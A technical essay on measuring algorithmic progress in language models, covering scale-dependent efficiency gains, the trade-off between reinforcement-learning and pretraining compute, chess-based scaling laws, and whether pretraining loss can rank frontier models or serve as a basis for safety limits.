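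The two studies' estimates differ much more for the Transformer than for total progress. Near 10^22 FLOP, the Transformer multiplies effective compute by 6.6 in Ho's model and by 352 in Gundlach's. Most of the remaining progress comes from a steady yearly trend in Ho's model, but in Gundlach's it comes from one change of architecture that became more valuable as training runs grew.

The 352 figure is extrapolated from runs of around 10^17 FLOP to a budget about 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total. I therefore put more trust in the finding that the gain grows than in any particular total.

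Uneven tuning is another weakness of the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and never did the same for LSTMs, so better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve. In these experiments, small batches and high momentum brought SGD, an older and simpler training procedure that researchers long thought unsuited to Transformers, within a factor of 1.67 of the standard procedure. The tests may also understate the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and Transformers gain more from long contexts.

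### Progress relative to what?

An algorithmic advantage that grows with scale can look like continuing progress even when the algorithm stays the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives an example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only increase compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold over those seven years, efficiency measured against LSTMs will appear to improve by about 39% a year.

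Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their extrapolated curves. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. The 63% follows from the fitted exponents, which imply that the gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's own compute, and from compute growth of 3.5-fold a year.

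Both rates describe the same models correctly. The first helps to estimate how much compute a 2012 method would need to match a current model. Forecasters need the second to predict how much better next year's model will be at this year's compute. Using the 63% rate for that forecast would count the effect of larger budgets twice, once as compute and once as algorithms. Small developers also benefited less from this progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that someone training with 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from the period's algorithms.

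A gain multiplier compares two models at one level of performance, while a gain function gives the multiplier at every level of compute.

The zero in this comparison depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models and compared the compute that dense and mixture-of-experts designs needed for equal loss. The mixture-of-experts advantage grew with compute for every design they tested. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, their formula predicts a more than sevenfold advantage at 10^22 FLOP, growing by about 26% with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the advantage over dense Transformers grows by about 13% a year.

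They checked the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One, which activated 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters while using about a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted size of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from smaller runs, of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

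Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this result and another study, which put the gain at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence. The two estimates differ so much that it remains unclear how fast the gain grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical argument on the other side. It derives the same exponents as for dense models when model size is measured in active parameters, and identifies conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constants.

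Mixture-of-experts models also change the best split between model size and data. At 10^22 FLOP, Tian and colleagues' fits imply that the best mixture-of-experts model trains on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense model. A developer short of fresh text might therefore get less than the full gain, and the multiplier would then depend on data as well as compute.

### Evidence for constant multipliers

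In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divide algorithms into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They class the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, based on published translation results. They also trained two sizes of a small language model for 50,000 steps each and measured how many steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model's final loss.

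| Change | Their classification | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-independent changes helped at both model sizes, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the team, defines compute-independent benefits as ones that appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate" with more compute. This definition is looser than requiring parallel curves, but the combined gain still does not clearly meet it.

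It is hard to draw a conclusion about scale from these two model sizes because both models trained for the same number of steps. The larger one therefore saw fewer tokens per parameter, and neither comparison was between compute-optimal runs. The experiment offers some support for multiplying gains. The three separate gains multiply to 3.65 in the smaller model and 1.92 in the larger, close to the joint gains of 3.48 and 1.80. FlashAttention, which mainly speeds up computation on the hardware, had a separate gain of 1.06 in the smaller model and 1.00 in the larger.

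Better evidence for a constant multiplier comes from optimizers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* compares three newer optimizers, including Muon, with the standard AdamW.

In this 2025 comparison, all three optimizers kept a steady gain of about 1.4 for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only when the researchers adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly for each model size. With a cruder rule for these settings, Muon's gain fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters, so poor tuning can make a constant multiplier look like one that shrinks with scale.

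Other optimizer gains depend on how long training lasts. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a version of Muon that keeps the magnitude of the parameters fixed saved the equivalent of 20% to 30% of tokens compared with AdamW for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The advantage grew as training went from one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, so a single multiplier would not fit both a compute-optimal run and an over-trained one.

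The most careful recent test, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), found both shifts and tilts in the same set of experiments. The researchers tuned each architecture separately and compared compute-optimal runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. One change made the model deeper. Another, the boundary operator, rescaled the signal between blocks of layers and added back the output of an early block. A third, model growth, started training with fewer layers and added copies of trained ones partway through.

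| Change to a standard Transformer | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper model | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Deeper model and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Both, plus model growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth is a constant multiplier over this range, while the gains from the boundary operator and model growth increase with scale. The separate gains from depth and the boundary operator multiply to 1.21 and 1.35, very close to their joint gains of 1.19 and 1.34. Gains can therefore multiply together without staying constant across scales, so a forecaster needs to check both properties.

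On a second corpus, the full combination had a gain of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP, and Chen and colleagues project 2.7 at 10^25. To check the extrapolation, they trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model using eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. That run tests the new architecture's curve, but the gain of 1.8 that they give for this budget also relies on the standard Transformer's extrapolated curve.

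Treating the gain as a constant 1.6 would understate it by about 40% at 10^25 FLOP, a much smaller error than for the LSTM. Detecting such a change in the exponent takes careful tuning. When Chen and colleagues reused the standard Transformer's settings for the boundary operator instead of tuning it separately, its improvement in the exponent disappeared.

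## Reinforcement-learning compute and pretraining compute

Most of the gains described so far come from pretraining. To include RL in effective compute, a forecaster needs to know how much pretraining compute one FLOP of RL can replace, and whether the answer changes with the test or with inputs that the index leaves out.

### Counting RL compute

RL takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model generates the text it learns from. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, generating the attempts takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Running a frozen copy of the model over them, which limits how far training can drift, takes another 2. Updating the parameters takes 6, as in pretraining, so the total is 10, or 8 without the frozen copy. The count includes the tokens of all attempts, including failed ones.

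Other researchers count GPU-hours, but Shen and colleagues prefer FLOP for comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining, because GPU-hours also depend on how efficiently each stage uses the hardware.

Two runs with the same RL compute can use it differently. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the total into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring. They trained language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs used about 72% of their compute for updates when simple rules scored the answers. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the compute. These shares maximize each scoring system's own reward. The best share for updates was often higher when runs were judged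 by final-answer accuracy than by a common measure of reasoning quality, but the differences were small and few runs were repeated.

The best split also changed with model size. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) similarly finds that the best number of attempts per problem rises with sampling compute, then levels off at a point that depends on the model, the amount of data and the difficulty of the problems. The rate at which extra attempts substitute for extra updates therefore depends on inputs outside the RL stage, so a single figure for RL compute is an approximation even before anyone combines it with pretraining compute.

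### The ceiling on RL

Scores usually rise quickly during RL and then flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this with a saturating curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and a larger B makes the rise steeper. The formula applies to one model with one set of training problems.

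The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, and tested the models on problems held out from training. The fitted curves for four of the runs were:

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Same model, longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Same model, larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
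| Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

On the standard recipe's curve, the model achieves 93% of its possible gain after 10,000 GPU-hours and 99.9% after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than 7% of that gain.

A ceiling limits how far RL can replace pretraining. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute. Scout's pass rate rises past 0.65 on the way to 0.71, but under the standard recipe no amount of RL would take the smaller model to 0.65. The isoquant for a pass rate of 0.65 therefore never reaches the smaller model. Similarly, no amount of compute could make up for missing text once the loss had reached its floor.

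Scout also has a different architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Shen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using ten chess models that all had 20 million parameters but were pretrained on different numbers of tokens. For each model, they fitted a ceiling, the level that RL could eventually reach. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. They rose as pretraining loss fell, and a linear fit to that loss explained 90% of the variation.

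The ceiling also depends on the RL recipe. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with higher numerical precision, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, however, once they had improved the rest of the recipe. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling by more than the error margin of about 0.02. How far RL can replace pretraining therefore depends on methods that developers are still improving.

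A ceiling is hard to estimate from a short run. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the next 50,000 GPU-hours followed it closely. A power law fitted to the same early data gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 if the fit left out the first 5,000 hours.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the saturating curve with a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both laws, and then continued to step 350. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. Beyond that point, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while a run on mathematics and code flattened. The log-linear law must eventually fail, since no pass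 rate can exceed 100%. RL can keep replacing pretraining while the law holds, but a forecaster with data from short runs may be unable to tell when it will fail.

### Agents trained by RL alone

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents without pretraining to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They split compute only between a larger model and more experience of the game. As compute C increased, the best model size, measured in FLOP per frame of play, grew as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, so the number of frames grew as C^0.56 and C^0.57. Over a 1,000-fold increase in compute, the best ratio of frames to model size rises by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6, which is a moderate departure from homotheticity.

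The choice of output measure strongly affected the forecasts. The average game score extrapolated poorly because game designers assign points in ways that don't track learning smoothly. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared every pair of agents on the same 1,024 versions of the game, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. The best rating rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. Final runs at 10^19 FLOP, 100 times the compute at which the team had tuned the training settings, were rated about 80 points below the prediction in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in the expected win rate.

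In 2023, Jacob Hilton and colleagues avoided choosing a score by rating each agent on the least compute needed to match it, which is the same as effective compute. Zheng and colleagues point out that this measure can help divide a budget but cannot predict performance. It is a case of the trivial index, because it relabels the output as an amount of compute.

The smooth pattern also broke down in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. This is probably because the agents first learned to fight enemies, then largely gave up fighting when they learned to enter a dungeon. Replacing one skill with another needed no extra capacity, so the smaller model could benefit from seeing more of the game with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law covers every RL environment. Their agents are very different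 from language models, which start RL with a great deal of knowledge, but the result is a reason not to assume that a smooth overall trend implies smooth isoquants.

### A joint law from chess

Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and RL in the same experiment. They pretrained chess models, fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

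The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Each run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Most stopped well before their scores flattened, so the team used a log-linear law for RL and let pretraining determine its level and slope:

R = f(L(N,T)) + g(N,T) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref).

R is pass@1, the share of puzzles that the model solves on one attempt. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and L the pretraining loss. C_RL is RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10^20 FLOP. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

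The level depends strongly on loss. The fitted function is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L),

so a fall in loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score from 14% to 24%. The rank correlation between loss and the score after RL was −0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 10^20. Part of the evidence at the upper end is extrapolated. By the FLOP formula, a 20-million-parameter model would use less than 10^19 FLOP in 5,000 steps even if every attempt reached the maximum length, so its score at 10^20 comes from extending its own fitted line.

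The slope rises with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84 on a logarithmic scale. Adding model size improves the fit, which gives

g(N,T) = constant + 0.017 × log₁₀ T + 0.0085 × log₁₀ N,

with coefficients rounded from the reported fits. A model pretrained on ten times as many tokens gains about 1.7 percentage points more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out runs, refitting and predicting the missing scores.

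| Runs predicted | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One run, using its measured pretraining loss | 1.0 |
| One run, predicting its loss from N and T | 1.9 |
| All runs of one model size, predicting their loss | 2.4 |
| Only the 680-million-parameter runs, predicting their loss | 4.8 |
| New runs with 32 and 410 million parameters, predicting their loss | 2.3 |

The law predicts the height of an RL curve better than its slope. When the law also had to predict the loss, it fitted the median run less well than that run's own average score did, although this is a harsh standard because some of the curves were almost flat.

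The team then checked the pattern in mathematics. They pretrained a language model of about 1 billion parameters and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They gave each version the same fine-tuning, then RL on school and competition problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The experiment supports the general form of the law, but it doesn't show whether the slope depends on tokens or on loss, because all the versions had the same number of parameters and loss fell as tokens rose.

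### Does loss summarize size and tokens?

That distinction determines whether a single index can summarize parameters and tokens when RL compute is outside the group. Pretraining loss is the natural candidate for this index. Parameters and tokens pass the Leontief–Sono test if the substitution rate between them stays the same when RL compute changes.

Write c for log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref), f′ for the change in f per unit of loss, and use the subscripts N and T for the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters or tokens, calculated from the local slope. In proportional terms, the substitution rate is

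(f′L_N + c g_N)/(f′L_T + c g_T).

The numerator is the score gained from more parameters, and the denominator is the score gained from more tokens. RL compute enters only through c, which drops out if

g_N/g_T = L_N/L_T.

This equation holds everywhere only if g depends on N and T through loss alone. Two models with the same loss would then have the same RL slope, regardless of how their pretraining compute was split between N and T.

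At a compute-optimal point, a 1% increase in parameters reduces loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens, so L_N/L_T is 1. In the fitted slope, tokens have about twice the weight of parameters, so g_N/g_T is about one half. Weak separability fails because these two ratios differ.

The fitted constants determine the size of the failure. For a compute-optimal chess model with a loss of 0.50, where the irreducible loss is 0.412, more parameters and more tokens both raise the score at a rate of 13.8 points per tenfold increase when RL compute is 10^20 FLOP. With less RL, parameters become more valuable relative to tokens.

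| RL compute (FLOP) | Points per tenfold increase in parameters | Points per tenfold increase in tokens | Extra tokens that 1% more parameters replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 1.29% |
| 10^18 | 12.1 | 10.4 | 1.16% |
| 10^19 | 13.0 | 12.1 | 1.07% |
| 10^20 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 1.00% |

A thousandfold change in RL compute changes the substitution rate by less than a third. This calculation gives tokens twice the weight of parameters, but that ratio is uncertain because it was fitted to only four model sizes. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law leaving out one size at a time, tokens always had the larger weight, but the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 4.8.

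There is also a good case that loss alone is accurate enough. It predicts the slope fairly well on the harder puzzles used for the main fit, but less well on easier ones, where the stronger models were near their ceiling. A formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens fits better, but it is also more flexible, so some of the improvement may come from fitting noise.

Scores at different RL budgets support the same conclusion. At each of four reference amounts of RL compute, from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, an exponential function of loss explained 97% to 98% of the variation in fitted scores. A run's slope is the difference between its scores at two of these amounts, divided by the number of tenfold steps between them. If loss determined both scores exactly, it would also determine the slope. Any effect of other factors on the slope must therefore fit within the small scatter around the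 exponential curves.

A second chess model with half the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens of the compute-optimal one would also have a loss of 0.50. Under the fitted law, it would gain about 0.6 percentage points more than the compute-optimal model from each tenfold increase in RL compute. After a hundredfold increase, it would have gained 1.2 points more, which is about the law's typical error when the loss is known.

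Shen and colleagues also used the law to search for the best division of a total budget among model size, pretraining tokens and RL. The best number of tokens did not differ systematically from the number that minimizes pretraining loss for the same pretraining compute. In these experiments, a developer could plan pretraining by loss alone with little harm to the result after RL. Loss fails the test as an exact index, but it works as an approximate one for small chess models that are near compute-optimal.

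### The best share for RL

Combining pretraining compute and RL compute into one index with proportional units requires more. A FLOP costs about the same in either stage, so a homothetic index would have the same best RL share at every budget. At the best split, the last FLOP has to be equally useful in both stages. This gives

C_RL/C_pt = (points per tenfold increase in RL compute)/(points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute),

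where C_pt is pretraining compute. With the earlier invented index √(PR), both gains are always equal and the best RL share is always half.

In the chess law, the best RL share of compute rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million, with each size measured at the budget where it first becomes the best choice. Excluding fine-tuning, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute rises from 0.25 to 0.39, so the law is not homothetic. Under the law's form, the share rises because pretraining eventually brings smaller gains as loss approaches its floor, while more pretraining tokens make the RL slope steeper.

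The measured runs agree with the trend. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share of runs on the frontier rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The exact shares are less certain because the predicted score is nearly flat around its peak, so a range of splits gives almost the same result, but that whole range moved up with compute. A developer who kept the share constant over a modest increase in budget would lose little in score.

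Frontier developers have changed the proportions much more than this. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained to reason by RL, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3. RL compute can grow much faster than pretraining compute while developers are raising its share from almost nothing. An index with fixed weights would have to hold over a wide range of proportions, and the chess results give no reason to expect that it would.

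### One attempt or sixteen

All of these results use pass@1. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, the problem contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average. RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16. Suppose a model solves each of two puzzles on 30% of attempts before RL, and afterward solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 45%, while pass@16 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

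In chess, RL raised pass@1 substantially in every run. Pass@16 also improved for the 20-million-parameter models, mostly near the start of RL. For larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and extra pretraining often raised it more than spending the same compute on RL did.

The two measures therefore have different isoquants. On a graph with pretraining compute on the vertical axis and RL compute on the horizontal axis, the pass@1 isoquants slope downward, since a developer can replace some pretraining with more RL and keep the same score. The pass@16 isoquants are almost horizontal in the larger models, and they slope upward wherever RL lowers the score. A run with less pretraining and more RL can match another run on pass@1 and still do worse on pass@16, so no single index of the two kinds of compute can rank runs correctly on both.

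Shen and colleagues traced the difference to how RL affected individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mainly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened a correct move that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already favored, which made repeated attempts less likely to find alternatives.

Language models show a similar pattern, with exceptions. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured performance with up to 1,024 attempts. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task that the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved before RL, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the change in pass@1024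 on a programming benchmark. The trade-off between pretraining and RL can therefore depend on both the RL problems and the number of attempts.

The effect also appears in tests of factual recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that the advantage of models trained with RL is large for up to 64 attempts and narrows as the number approaches 256. Limits on answer length can affect the comparison. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), standard RL reduced pass@256 from 0.512 to 0.483 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but a 4-billion-parameter model went from 0.633 to 0.642. Before RL, 22% of the larger model's answers ran past the length limit, compared with 1% afterward. Some of its gain may therefore come from more answers fitting within the limit, rather than from a wider range of solutions.

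Pretraining loss may also fail to capture coverage, the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews work arguing that the outcome of later RL depends on coverage and not on loss alone. But in the chess experiments, loss was a good guide to coverage. Before RL, it explained 89% of the variation in pass@16 and 77% of the variation in pass@1.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tracked robot-control models through pretraining on demonstrations. Later versions of a model had higher average success on the tasks (pass@1), but success within many attempts peaked earlier, and the peak moved earlier still as the number of attempts grew. Versions with similar pass@1 could perform differently after further training if their success within many attempts differed. A forecaster who rated those versions by pass@1 would give them nearly the same effective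 compute and miss the difference in how much RL could improve them.

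## Whether one number ranks frontier models

Shen and colleagues could vary pretraining and RL separately because their chess models were small and cheap. Nobody outside the companies can do that with frontier models. But in November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for their models, which outsiders can compare with the models' benchmark scores.

### The case for loss as a shared measure

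OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. On this view, progress in prediction is the main thing to track, so Pachocki wants perplexity to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. GPT-4o's loss of roughly 0.904 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so predicting the next token was about as hard for the model as guessing among two or three equally likely options.

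As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

Unlike raw compute, loss on a fixed text reflects most improvements in pretraining, whatever their source. A developer can also measure it directly, without the reference recipe that effective compute requires. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly argued in a personal capacity that perplexity is a better basis for limits than compute, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this argument in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

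OpenAI measured the 13 models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz points out two surprising similarities in the graph. GPT-4 has nearly the same loss as GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and GPT-4.5 has nearly the same loss as GPT-5.5. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and it fell substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

The two models in each pair have clearly different public capability scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the release in September 2024 of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153, a gap equal to almost two years of progress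 at that rate. GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5.5 scores 159.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and a comparison of individual models. The reply's capability scores use AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. The table combines the loss and AECI figures that the Japanese news site oaoage gives in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) with the public ECI scores. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name of the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

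| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 (fixed by the scale) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 | 134.3 (129.9 to 138.7) |
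| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 | 141.8 (139.7 to 143.1) |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 AECI points but have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, yet scores 12 points lower. Benchmark noise is unlikely to explain that 12-point gap, because the public intervals for the two models are far from overlapping. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

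Pretraining loss does not summarize all of training, because it leaves out what a developer does in the RL stage. If capability depended on pretraining loss alone, GPT-4o and o3 would have about the same score, and they do not. A lower loss does not always mean a better model either, since that rule would rank GPT-4.5 above o3.

The hypothesis that capability is a function G(L, R) of pretraining loss L and reinforcement learning R has not been refuted. Under this hypothesis, loss summarizes the pretraining inputs but not RL, so two models with equal loss may still differ in capability if their RL differed. A refutation would require two models that reached the same loss with different mixtures of parameters and data, received the same RL, and still differed in capability. None of Kaplan's pairs is known to meet these conditions. The chess law did show a small departure of this kind.

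The figures are also compatible with loss predicting capability when RL is roughly fixed. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the reasoning training of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. This is only one pair, however, and the two models' fine-tuning probably differed too. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

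The figures also do not rule out an index of all training inputs, including RL, that predicts AECI. Such an index always exists for a single output, since AECI itself can serve as the index. But no such index can predict both AECI and pretraining loss, because the two measures rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders.

Kaplan also objects that developers could get around a limit on loss. They could change the loss figure by altering how they train a model or how they format the test text. They could also move effort from pretraining to RL, which Kaplan thinks might be the more dangerous route. An economist would expect some of this shift, because the limit restricts one contributor to capability but not its substitute. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends instead to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

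### A break in loss and a steady capability trend

According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast in February 2026, based on a fit that leaves out an unreleased internal model. The ratio depends on how the trend is drawn, and METR's range is about four to ten, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss was already falling while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies use different test text, so only the slopes are comparable.

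METR finds no matching break in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI's method. In the public scores, ECI rose by 7.8 points from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or about 13 points a year. That is close to the rate of the previous year and a half, which is consistent with METR's finding, but the comparison covers only the first months after the break.

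Could the difference be a matter of scale? An ECI point has no natural size, and a different model of the benchmarks would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. Suppose, though, that capability were some smooth function φ of loss. Its speed would be

φ′(L) × dL/dt.

The factor φ′(L) is the same immediately before and after the break, so if loss began to change seven times as fast, capability measured on any smooth scale would too. Either capability depends on something besides loss, or one of the measurements is misleading.

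The loss measurement may be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph might be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens, the total loss stays the same but the loss per token rises, for example from 0.904 to 0.932. That shift is as large as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the curve before 2026 look flatter than it should, but it could not by itself produce the steep fall afterward.

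LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation of the fall. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. On this account, the company could then scale up several times in quick succession with computing power it already had, so the steep fall since February reflects catching up and a forecaster shouldn't extend it far. This plausibly explains the loss data, but it doesn't explain why capability failed to speed up as well.

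A rough calculation shows how awkward that is. Suppose ECI growth has two parts, one from falling loss and one from everything else, and a given fall in loss is always worth the same number of points. Total growth stays at about 14 points a year while loss starts to fall seven times as fast. Unless the other part turns negative, falling loss contributed at most 2 of the 14 points before the break. The 0.028 difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would then be worth at most about 2.5 points, but the actual gap in AECI is 10. If the acceleration were only fourfold, the limit would rise to about 4.5 points, which is still too low.

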